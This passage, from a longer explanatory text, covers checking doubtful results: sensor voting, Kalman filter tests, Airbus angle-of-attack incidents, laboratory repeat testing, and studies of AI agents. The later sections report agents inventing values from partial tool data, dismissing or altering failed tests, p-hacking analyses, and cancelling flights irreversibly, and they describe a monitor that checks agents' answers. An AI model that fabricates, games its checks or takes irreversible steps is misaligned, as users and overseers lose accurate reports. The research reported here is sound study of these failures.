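Even then, the two wrong values would have to be close to each other to win the vote. A majority of three is therefore extremely reliable in theory, but the calculation depends on the faults being independent.

### Predicting the next reading

A computer can also doubt a single sensor if it has a model of how the quantity behaves. The standard method is the Kalman filter, a program that predicts each reading and then corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. Both the prediction and the sensor are somewhat uncertain, so the filter compares the squared prediction error with the variance it should expect:

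(*z* − *ẑ*)² / (*P* + *R*)

- *z* is the reading and *ẑ* is the predicted reading.
- *P* is the variance of the prediction, the square of its standard deviation.
- *R* is the variance of the sensor's own scatter.

If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, this ratio follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 for 5% of correct readings and 6.63 for 1% of them. An engineer chooses the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

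Suppose the filter predicts 4.0 °C for a cold store with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The expected variance of the difference between the reading and the prediction is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A reading of 4.8 °C gives 0.8² / 0.25 = 2.56, which passes the 1% test. A reading of 5.5 °C gives 1.5² / 0.25 = 9, so the filter rejects it.

When the filter accepts a reading, it moves its estimate a fraction *P*/(*P* + *R*) of the way towards that reading. Here the fraction is 36%, so the 4.8 °C reading raises the estimate from 4.0 to 4.29 °C. When the filter rejects a reading, it keeps its prediction and increases *P*, because it has gone longer without a usable measurement.

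Unlike a fixed limit, the threshold adapts to circumstances. A reading of 5.5 °C would pass if the prediction were less certain, for example just after a delivery, provided the model accounts for deliveries.

### When the model is wrong

The test measures how much a reading differs from a model's prediction, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the filter assumes that the cold store's temperature hardly changes, and adds only 0.0324 to its prediction variance between readings, which come every ten minutes. If someone leaves the door open and the air warms by 1 °C between readings, the reading will differ from the prediction even though the thermometer is working perfectly.

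| Reading | Prediction | Expected variance | Squared error ÷ variance | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 4.00 °C | 0.25 | 4.0 | Accept |
| 6 °C | 4.36 °C | 0.25 | 10.8 | Reject |
| 7 °C | 4.36 °C | 0.28 | 24.7 | Reject |
| 8 °C | 4.36 °C | 0.31 | 42.1 | Reject |

Once the filter has rejected one good reading, its estimate stops moving and the next good reading looks even less plausible. The expected variance grows, but the squared error grows much faster. If the temperature levelled off at 20 °C, the filter would reject more than 1,100 readings over almost eight days before its uncertainty grew large enough to accept one.

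An agent makes the same mistake when it rejects a new version number because its training data ended too early. A run of rejections in the same direction is a sign of this mistake, since random scatter rarely produces one. A drifting thermometer could also cause the run, and the filter can't distinguish the two causes on its own. If a second thermometer shows the same rise, the error is probably in the model.

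A stuck sensor can make the ratio too small. If the thermometer sticks at 4.0 °C and the model predicts 4.0 °C, every reading passes with a ratio of zero. The ratio averages about 1 for a working sensor and a good model, so a long series of values near zero is also suspicious.

### Two blocked sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a flight to check its systems, killing all seven people on board, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its three angle-of-attack sensors. *Hands across the sea* (2011), by the BEA investigators David and Sartorius, explains that water got into two of the sensors and froze at altitude.

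*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reprints BEA's findings that the sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These angles were almost identical and normal for cruising flight, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

The A320 has automatic protections that normally prevent a pilot from slowing it into a stall. The crew wanted to see them work, so they reduced speed at about 3,000 feet and waited. The airline's checklist was derived from an Airbus programme that called for this check at 14,000 feet. As the plane slowed, its angle of attack rose, but the protections never started because the two sensors that controlled them still showed their cruising values.

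The third sensor was working and triggered the stall warning when the speed had fallen to 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings ended. However, its correct value did not activate the protections. One Airbus pilot, vilas (2015), says in the forum thread *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* that the computers had rejected the third sensor by two votes to one. The BEA findings that Albright reprints include no such vote. They establish only that the third sensor worked and that the protections failed because the other two had stuck.

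Comparing sensors caused another problem after the stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed measurements diverged, and the flight control system treated all three air data computers as failed. The system then switched off automatic trim, which had already moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and the captain did not correct the trim by hand. Sensors can therefore disagree because what they measure is really behaving in an extreme way.

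One automatic comparison did detect the blocked sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The results differed, and a small display showed a message to check the weight, which BEA concluded the crew had not noticed. The second calculation was useful because it did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors.

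### A working sensor voted out

BFU's report on the Pamplona incident documents a vote against a working sensor. On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The stall protection starts at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster. When that angle fell below the frozen values, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain levelled it by pulling hard on the stick. During the descent, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes as not frozen.

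The rule makes this outcome almost inevitable. Suppose sensor 3 correctly read 1.0 degree. The average of 4.2, 4.6 and 1.0 is 3.3, so the frozen sensors are 0.9 and 1.3 degrees from the average and the working one is 2.3 degrees from it. When two of three values nearly agree, the third is always about twice as far from the average as either of them, whether it is right or wrong.

Technicians on the ground made the same inference at first. They suggested that the crew switch off the unit connected to sensor 3 if necessary, but doing so changed nothing. After looking at the angle-of-attack values, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which also disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

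Unlike a working sensor, the frozen sensors had stopped moving. Another contributor to the forum thread proposed rejecting any sensor that stays at exactly the same value for several minutes while altitude, speed and engine thrust change. Airbus had already added a check on each sensor's own behaviour, alongside the comparison of all three, to software for the larger A330, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. After the Pamplona incident, the European regulator, EASA, first required an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three units. It then issued a directive on replacing the sensors, *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015).

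### How much agreement is worth

In both Airbus cases, cold disabled two sensors in nearly the same position. Engineers call this a common cause of failure. Air France Flight 447 is another example. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice crystals obstructed its airspeed probes and made several sources of air data unreliable.

Even a rare cause that affects every sensor can produce more simultaneous failures than independent faults do. In the earlier calculation, two of three sensors failed together on 3 flights in a million. If one in ten of each sensor's faults came from a cause that affects all three, all three would fail together on about 100 flights in a million. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same type would hardly change that figure.

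Bayes' theorem gives the value of agreement between any two sources:

P(wrong | both agree) / P(right | both agree) = [P(wrong) / P(right)] × [*a* / *b*]

Here P(wrong) is the probability that the first source's value is wrong, before the agent consults the second. The second source gives the same value with probability *a* if the first is wrong and *b* if it is right. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time, and 1 in 20 of the second source's errors would match the first source's error.

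| Second source | *a* | *b* | Chance that the shared value is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 0.5% | 90% | 0.06% |
| Copies the first half the time | 50% | 95% | 5.6% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Agreement with an independent source reduces the doubt to about 1 in 1,600, but agreement with copies of the first source doesn't reduce it at all, however many there are. An agent therefore needs to consider how likely the second source is to repeat the first one's mistake. Comparing closely related sources can still reveal errors, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

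### Web pages and sub-agents

Suppose an agent searches for the year a company was founded, and five pages say 1987. If four of them took the year from the fifth, the agent has only one independent source. Identical phrases or the same unusual misspelling suggest copying. The agent can also follow each page's references back to where the claim first appeared. An entry in an official company register supports a newspaper article better than a second article would, unless the journalist took the date from the register.

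Yang and colleagues' search experiment was an extreme case, because a single language model had rewritten all the results to support the same wrong answer. An agent that judged the answer by how many pages supported it would have become more confident in it with each page.

Sub-agents may be even less independent than web pages. Suppose an agent asks three sub-agents to find the notice period in a contract, and all three return 30 days. If they run on the same model, they may all misread the same clause. If they read the same scan, they may all miss an amendment on a page the scanner skipped. Giving them different roles or differently worded instructions doesn't change the model or the scan. A model from another developer is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes, but it may have been trained on much of the same text, and it would still be reading the incomplete scan.

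The agent should vary whatever is most likely to be wrong. If it doubts the scan, it needs another copy of the contract. If it doubts the reading, it can use a different model or a program that searches the text for every mention of notice. It should also ask the second sub-agent without revealing the first one's answer, which the second might otherwise repeat.

### When a tool contradicts what the agent sees

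Some agents have a second source built in. A vision-language model can look at a picture itself and call tools that detect objects or read text in it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight model, for its best answer immediately before and after each tool call. Over 15,782 calls, the tool's output changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time.

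To find out how often faulty tools were responsible, Liu and colleagues had another vision-language model compare a sample of tool outputs with the images. In 309 cases, the output was wrong but the agent's answer before the call had been right. The agent's answer became wrong in 43 of these cases (13.9%). They treat this as a rough estimate because two runs of the labelling model disagreed on 35% of the sample about whether the output was correct or could be checked.

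They also tested a direct contradiction. They showed the agent a photograph containing an object and replaced the detector's output with a message saying that the tool either had or had not found the object. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the object being visible.

| Instructions | Tool reports the object | Tool denies the object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
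| Distrust tools that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

This effect is much larger than the 13.9%, probably because the false message answered the agent's exact question, while many ordinary tool errors concern some other part of the picture. The sceptical instruction helped but did not restore the model's original confidence. Because the object was always present, the test doesn't show whether the instruction would also make an agent ignore a detector that correctly found no object.

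Liu and colleagues' remedy is a small program that decides before each call whether the tool is worth using. It reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Across two models, it cut the use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, to 64–69% of the original without lowering average accuracy. But the program doesn't receive the tool's output, so it can't recognize a wrong one. Skipping calls also gives the agent fewer chances to compare the tool's output with its own reading of the picture. An agent that keeps both sources should record its own reading before it calls the tool, then compare the two.

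The model and the tool are only partly independent, since both use the same image. If the camera is dirty or points at the wrong shelf, both can give the same wrong answer. A scale under the shelf or a second camera would provide better evidence.

### When someone falsifies the readings

All these methods assume that faults occur independently of the checks. Ice can produce an angle that passes, but only by chance. But someone who knows the checks can deliberately choose values that are within the limits, agree with one another and are close to the model's predictions. Passing the checks is then poor evidence that the values are true.

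Adding sources helps only if the same person can't control them too. Someone who controls two of three sensors can decide a majority vote, and one person can publish the same false claim on many websites. An attacker may be able to make two sensors fail together if they share a password or a network connection, even if they would never fail together by accident.

Protection has to start with controlling who can reach the sensor, change its settings or edit the database. The channel between the source and the agent also needs protection. A digital signature lets the agent's software verify that a reading came from a particular device and that nobody altered it on the way, but the reading could still be false if someone tampered with the device or the air around it. When someone could gain by deceiving the agent, the agent needs at least one source that person can't reach.

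## Confirming a doubtful result

A failed limit check, a sudden jump or a disagreement between two sources can make an agent doubt a result, but none of them shows for certain whether the result is wrong. To find out, the agent can repeat the measurement exactly, use another method or measure a fresh specimen. It can also run a known-answer test, using the same instrument to measure something whose true value it already knows.

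### Which errors each check can reveal

Suppose an analyser reports a potassium of 7.4 mmol/L, and the laboratory estimates a 10% chance that this is wrong. A bad specimen, either mislabelled or contaminated, accounts for 7 percentage points of that, a one-off slip such as an air bubble in the analyser for 2, and a persistent fault such as a wrong calibration for 1. Suppose also that each check catches 99% of the errors it can reveal and never rejects a correct result. The last column shows the chance that the 7.4 is still wrong if it passes the check.

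| Check | One-off slip | Persistent analyser fault | Bad specimen | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tube, same analyser | Reveals | Misses | Misses | 8.2% |
| Same tube, different type of analyser | Reveals | Reveals | Misses | 7.2% |
| Fresh specimen, same analyser | Reveals | Misses | Reveals | 1.2% |
| Control sample with a known value | Misses | Reveals | Misses | 9.1% |
| Fresh specimen, different type of analyser | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | 0.1% |

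Retesting a mislabelled tube doesn't reveal the error, because the analyser measures the blood in the tube correctly both times. It gets 7.4 twice, and the laboratory reports a "confirmed" value for a patient whose blood it never tested. The second 7.4 was just as likely with the wrong name on the tube as with the right one, so it is no evidence about the label. In this example, the chance of a bad specimen rises slightly, from 7.0% to 7.1%, because the repeat has ruled out most measurement slips. Only a new blood sample can reveal the mistake, and whoever draws it has to check the patient's identity again.

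Repeating works well against slips, and it exposed the baby's false lipase result in Utrecht.

An agent that doubts Harbour Dental's balance can look the customer up again by its registration number and then request the balance, which is the equivalent of drawing fresh blood. An agent following the *verify* instruction that Yang and colleagues tested would make this kind of substantially different check.

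Testing the control sample leaves the most doubt about this one potassium result. But a persistent fault affects every specimen the analyser measures, so one control that detects it can protect hundreds of results, which repeating a single specimen can't do.

### Repeating critical laboratory values

Many laboratories repeat every test that gives a critical value before they report the result. *When Less Is Better* (Geaghan, 2015) cites a survey in which 61% of laboratories always did so. The habit dates from a time when analysers were less precise and staff did more steps by hand.

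In the largest test of the practice, *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*, Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012) examined 25,553 repeated results from 30 common tests at a large hospital. They counted the first result as an error if it differed from the verified one by more than American quality standards allow. They found 668 errors (2.6%), and 85% of those lay outside the analyser's measurement range. Only 102 errors (0.4% of all repeats) were inside the range.

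The 85% is a share of errors, so a laboratory can't use it to work out how often an out-of-range result is wrong. *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values* (Niu, Yan and colleagues, 2013) reports how often critical values were wrong in a sample of 601 potassium, sodium, calcium and glucose results from Jinan, China.

| First result | Repeats | Differed by more than the permitted amount |
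|---|---|---|
| Inside the measurement range | 572 | 12 (2.1%) |
| Outside the measurement range | 29 | 12 (41.4%) |

Eleven of the 12 discrepancies outside the range were glucose results above 33.3 mmol/L, the highest value the analyser can measure accurately. Staff diluted these samples into the range before repeating the test, then multiplied the result to correct for the dilution. One sample's result rose from 70.7 to 96.3. Diluting the sample first is closer to using a different method than to plain repetition, and it corrected for a limitation that the manufacturer had documented.

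Similarly, an agent can query the order service one week at a time so that every list stays below the 1,000-row limit.

Most of the discrepancies inside the range were small, but in 5 of the 12, the second value was no longer critical. For example, one potassium result rose from 2.49, just below the critical limit of 2.5, to 3.00. A discrepancy doesn't show which value is right, so in such cases the laboratory ran a third test and reported the average of the two closest results.

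The share of repeat tests judged necessary depends heavily on how far the second result may differ from the first. *Termination of Repeat Testing in Chemical Laboratories Based on Practice Guidelines* (Soleimani, Azadi and colleagues, 2021) examined 7,714 repeats at a liver transplant centre in Shiraz, Iran, and judged about a quarter of them necessary. This is roughly ten times the rate that Deetz and colleagues found, but the limits in Shiraz were very narrow, at 0.82% for calcium and 0.5% for chloride. In 60.5% of the repeats, the value changed by less than 1%. When the laboratory replaced staff judgment with written rules, the rate of repeats fell by 38%, but the share that were unnecessary fell only from 77% to 74%. The rules saved time and money but were not much better than staff judgment at picking out wrong results.

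Repeating a test also delays the report. In the study by Deetz and colleagues, the median delay for a critical value ranged from 5 minutes for blood gases to 17 minutes for glucose. A check must prevent more loss than it causes, and the loss here includes late treatment for a patient in danger. In a survey that Geaghan cites, one in five laboratories knew of harm to a patient in the previous year from late reporting of a critical result.

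Niu et al. and Geaghan both conclude that laboratories should stop repeating critical values that fall inside the measurement range. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that 98% of such values are correct. In Jinan and Shiraz, staff repeated the test on the same specimen, so matching results from a mislabeled tube would have counted as agreement. The Shiraz study also excluded results below the measurement range, which mostly came from tubes with too little blood and needed a new specimen.

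### The bedside glucose meter

The handheld meters nurses use at the bedside are the main exception. Geaghan describes a study of glucose readings below 40 or above 600 milligrams per decilitre, which made up 0.24% of all readings. Staff repeated about 80% of them within ten minutes. Only 54.9% of the repeats were acceptably close to the first reading, which meant within 15 milligrams per decilitre for low values and within 20% for high ones.

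A laboratory can retest the same tube of blood, but a bedside meter needs a new drop each time. A repeat therefore tests both how the nurse collected the blood and how the meter measured it. The researchers suspected that collection was causing the errors. Sugar on the patient's finger, for example, can make a normal blood sugar level look dangerously high.

Repeat readings agreed with the first more often when both came from the same person or the same meter. Geaghan reports this as higher accuracy, but it could also mean that the same person made the same mistake twice. A different nurse with a different meter would better test whether a reading is right, even though the two readings would agree less often.

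An agent is in the nurse's position when its instrument is imprecise or the steps before the measurement often go wrong, as when it asks a language model to read an amount from a blurred photograph. Having the model read the same photograph again may catch a mistake by the model, but taking a new photograph may also remove the blur.

### Agents that build on partial data

Kaynar and colleagues studied how often agents try to confirm what a faulty tool returns. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks that require two to seven tool calls. The agents work with real files and databases, a local web server, a command line and a calculator. Software makes one chosen call go wrong, and each task has another route to the correct answer.

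Four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate model compared every final answer with the truth. It labelled an answer a fabrication if the answer stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
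|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | Same damage | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
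| Not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication in every agent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table without an error message, and the agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The true fabrication rate for this fault is probably higher than the measured 38.3%, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row to begin with.

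Using a better model only partly reduced fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all its runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% versus 67.6%), but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the data itself caused the fabrication by keeping the faulty call the same and changing only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. An instruction never to invent a value reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data (38% before, 40% after), where an agent that has not noticed the missing rows has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

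When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabrication. More repeats would probably not have helped, because both faults were persistent. An agent that repeated the call would have received damaged data again and might have taken this as confirmation. It needed another way to get the answer, or a separate count of the rows.

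When a persistent fault produced an error message, agents that retried the failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because the frequent retriers had mostly received an outright refusal, such as a denied permission, which contains no information an agent could use to construct a false answer. They also found the correct answer less often, in 10.9% of runs compared with 45.1% for agents that retried once or not at all.

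### A monitor that checks the answer in code

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with some ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each further step and can advise the agent up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it in this order:

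1. **Is there a value to check?** Code extracts the main values from the answer. If it finds none, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
2. **Does the arithmetic hold?** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor rejects the answer if the two differ.
3. **Did the values come from a tool?** The monitor rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. The recalculation has to come before this step, because a correctly calculated total may appear in no tool output at all.
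4. **Does the answer address the question?** Only here does a language model judge the answer, and only on whether the agent has answered a different question.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more, so a false alarm need not cost a correct answer.

An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no access to the truth, so it was guessing from how the answer looked. The final version asks the model a narrower question that it can answer from the text it is given, and code compares the numbers.

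| | No monitor | Code checks, without step 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Three of the four agents gave more correct answers with the full monitor. For the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrication fell by 6.9 points. Some of the overall improvement may come from a stronger model advising weaker ones during the run.

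The monitor helped least with partial data, where agents needed it most. It reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the last step did not reduce it at all. In 224 of the 324 runs, the monitor never activated, because only an error triggers it and a shortened list doesn't cause one. The $32,000 answer would also pass the final checks, because they compare the answer with the data the agent received, and $32,000 was the correct sum of those rows.

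### Testing a tool on known answers

A known-answer test can show that a tool is faulty before the agent has any doubtful result. Laboratories run such tests on control samples, which are manufactured materials whose concentration is approximately known. The American rule, as quoted by New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2021), requires "two control materials of different concentrations" on each day of testing, unless the laboratory has its own approved plan.

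Testing against one known value is not enough because a fault may not affect the reading at that value. A thermometer that reads 10% too high still shows 0 °C in melting ice, and one stuck at 4 °C passes any test at 4 °C. Testing at two values far apart would expose both faults.

The garden furniture company's agent could test the order service on a month whose total the accountants have confirmed. If it chose a February with 800 orders, the service would pass, because the hidden limit of 1,000 rows doesn't affect a list that short. The test has to resemble the doubtful case in whatever might affect the result, which here is the number of rows.

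*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates such tests for tools that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. When a trusted tool first comes into use, the software sends it up to 512 test inputs and stores the answers, leaving out details such as timestamps. Later it resends a random selection of those inputs and rejects the tool if the answers have changed too much.

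If a fault affects a share φ of the inputs, the chance that *m* random test inputs all miss it is

(1 − φ)^*m*

A fault that affects 1 input in 20 would escape 8 tests 66% of the time, but 64 tests only 4% of the time.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some tools with versions that returned altered values, then gave an agent 16 tasks. The tests reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received at least one wrong value from 15 to 9, and the number of wrong returns from 93 to 20. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the alteration. One of these tools stored data between calls, and its test inputs referred to data that had never been created. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The benchmark's success score was perfect in every condition, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the errors.

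Chen and colleagues also sent the same inputs to 59 publicly available tools over eleven weeks. Seven of them changed their answers although their version numbers stayed the same. At least six of these changes weren't faults. Three weather tools returned newer weather data, and three other tools had reworded their error messages. A known answer is therefore safest when it can't change, such as the sum of two numbers or the sales of a closed financial year.

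An agent can sometimes create a test whose answer it already knows. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), a guide to checking each part of such a system, suggests testing an agent's memory by writing data to it and then reading the data back. An agent can test a code executor in the same way by using it to print the number 1.

When an agent tests a program against a known answer, that answer also has to be correct. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs to calculate how structures deform under load. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misunderstood a property of the material, then used the same misunderstanding to calculate the expected test result. The program passed the test even though it was wrong. A published solution or a textbook example would have been a better standard.

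### Rechecking only the unwelcome results

Even a good check misleads if the agent uses it only on results it dislikes. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad product 5% of the time, and an inspector repeats it after every failure, up to three times, but stops at the first pass. If the errors are independent, a bad product gets through with probability

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With up to 14 attempts, the probability exceeds 50%. The next table compares this rule with others, assuming the test also wrongly fails 5% of good products.

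| Rule | Bad products that pass | Good products that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test once | 5% | 5% |
| Repeat until it passes, up to three times | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Test three times and follow the majority | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Taking the majority result of three tests reduces both false passes and false failures, because the inspector decides on the number of tests before seeing any result. Repeating a test until it passes nearly eliminates false failures but makes false passes more likely.

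Laboratories face this temptation with their own control samples. Many reject a control result more than two standard deviations from its expected value, but a working analyser produces such a result about 4.6% of the time. With two controls, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9%. *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* (Westgard, 2025), which drew over 1,280 responses, reports that 75% of laboratories repeat a control after it fails. Just over 5% keep repeating it until it gives an acceptable value, up from 3.7% in 2021.

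Repeating a control can be reasonable if the laboratory uses all the values to find out what is wrong. Westgard (2026), in *Repeating the control*, points out that one can't tell from the records whether staff did this or repeated the control until it passed, since both end with an acceptable value. He recommends replacing the two-standard-deviation limit with a combination of rules that reduces false alarms from 9% to 3%, so that staff have fewer failures to explain away.

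In drug manufacturing the practice is known as "testing into compliance". Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) links the warning against it to a 1993 American court case against Barr Laboratories. The American drug regulator's separate guidance, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), covers how manufacturers should evaluate results that fall outside the specification.

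Selective rechecking can also make a total less accurate than no rechecking at all. Suppose an agent collects 1,000 sales figures, of which 10 are £100 too low and 10 are £100 too high. The total is correct because the errors cancel out. If the agent is biased towards high sales and rechecks only the figures that look low, it may correct the 10 low errors and leave the 10 high ones. The total is then £1,000 too high, even though every correction was right.

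To avoid this, the agent should apply the same threshold for doubt in both directions. It can also recheck a random sample of the results it accepted, to find errors it tends to overlook.

### Failed tests that coding agents explain away

Coding agents write tests for their own programs. A failed test is a doubtful result, because the program may be wrong or the failure may have nothing to do with the agent's work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) recorded which explanation agents chose. Ten agents extended software features over several stages in 73 tasks. Hidden tests checked the code after each stage, but the agents did not see the results.

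In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had already existed. A simple way to find out whether a failure already existed is to run the same test on the code as it was at the start of the stage. Agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Some of the dismissals were probably right. Of the stages that ended with a failed test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of those that ended with a passed test. The agents' own tests were unreliable, so doubting them was reasonable, but the agents did so mainly when the tests failed. Nearly half of the stages that ended with a passed test also contained an error, and the agents usually stopped work there. When a stage had already gone wrong, only 24.5% of the passed tests that came after it were followed by success in the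 hidden tests.

*ANTE* (2026) describes an agent that ran the tests without its own change. The agent found that 13 still failed because of network errors, and concluded that its change had introduced no new failures. This comparison works like a control sample, since the change cannot have caused failures in code that doesn't contain it.

Among 249 failed submissions in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent had changed the test or its reading of the result to accommodate a discrepancy in 30 (12.0%). In another 15 (6.0%), it changed the program after testing and submitted it without testing again. These figures cover only failed submissions, so they don't show how often agents do either in general.

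Data analysis offers more room for selection because many analyses of the same data are defensible. An agent can run several and report the one with the most welcome result, a practice called p-hacking. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to do this in one setting but did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that even when nobody asked for a particular result, giving an agent a prior belief was enough to push its analysis towards that belief.

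*Inference after coding agents* proposes rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data to measure the bias. If the agent chooses a certain analysis mainly on subsets where the result looks favourable, its choice depends on the result, and a statistician can estimate how strongly and correct for it. Repeating only the chosen analysis would miss this dependence, because the agent would already have made its choice.

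## Deciding what to do and what to report

An agent may still doubt a result after checking it. The second source may be unavailable, or the decision may be too urgent to wait. The agent then has to choose what to do with the result and what to tell the people who rely on it.

### Comparing the two possible losses

Let *P* be the remaining probability that the result is wrong. As in the rule for when to check, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong result and *M* the loss from ignoring a correct one. Acting is the better choice when *P* × *L* is less than (1 − *P*) × *M*, that is, when

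*P* < *M* / (*L* + *M*)

Suppose an agent looks after a warehouse, and the carbon monoxide sensor gives a dangerously high reading. The sensor often fails in this way, so the agent estimates that the reading is 90% likely to be wrong. The company's payment service then reports a balance of £120,000 when the agent expected £12,000, and the agent again puts the chance of an error at 90%. Acting on the gas reading means evacuating the building. Acting on the balance means paying all £80,000 of outstanding bills at once.

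| | Gas reading | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error, *P* | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from acting if it is wrong, *L* | £2,000 of lost work | £3,000 in bank charges and failed payments |
| Loss from ignoring it if it is right, *M* | £5,000,000 for deaths and injuries | £20 for paying a day late |
| Expected loss from acting | £1,800 | £2,700 |
| Expected loss from ignoring | £500,000 | £2 |
| Act if *P* is below | 99.96% | 0.66% |

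The agent should evacuate the building but hold the payments, although the two results are equally doubtful. The amounts can be rough, because the limit for the gas reading would still be 99.6% even if an evacuation cost ten times as much.

The limit depends on the action as well as the instrument. If the sensor reads zero an hour later, acting on that reading means letting people back in. Acting on a wrong reading could kill someone, while ignoring a correct one costs another £2,000 of lost work, so the limit falls to 0.04%. This sensor can't meet that limit, so the agent needs a reading from another detector.

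Current agents don't seem to become more careful when more is at stake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one where it should refuse or ask a question. When the agents should have stopped, they refused 63.0% of the time if the task would change something, such as sending an email, and 62.0% if it only involved getting information.

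### Choices between acting and ignoring

The agent usually has other options besides acting on a result and ignoring it.

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Use the result | No delay and no extra work | An error carries over into every later step |
| Use it with a warning | The reader keeps the information and can weigh it | The reader may miss the warning |
| Withhold it | Nobody acts on a wrong value | A correct value may be urgent |
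| Take a reversible step | It limits the harm while the agent finds out more | It may cost something or be hard to undo |
| Ask a person | The person may know something the agent can't look up | The answer takes time and attention |

The best step is often one that makes sense whether the result is right or wrong. When the bank balance is in doubt, the agent can pay the most urgent bills up to £12,000, which either balance would cover. It can then ask the accountant, who may know that a customer has just paid a large invoice. In the warehouse, the agent should start the evacuation before asking someone to bring a portable detector, because waiting for an answer would leave people in the gas.

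The agent has to make sure a step really is reversible. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a traveller's flight before looking for a replacement, then found no suitable one. Searching first would have revealed the problem without changing anything.

### When laboratories release a doubtful result

Laboratories regularly face this choice when red blood cells burst during collection and spill their contents into the sample. *Practical recommendations for managing hemolyzed samples in clinical chemistry testing* (Lippi, Cadamuro and colleagues, 2018) advises laboratories to measure the damage and estimate how much it could change each result.

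| Possible shift | What the laboratory does |
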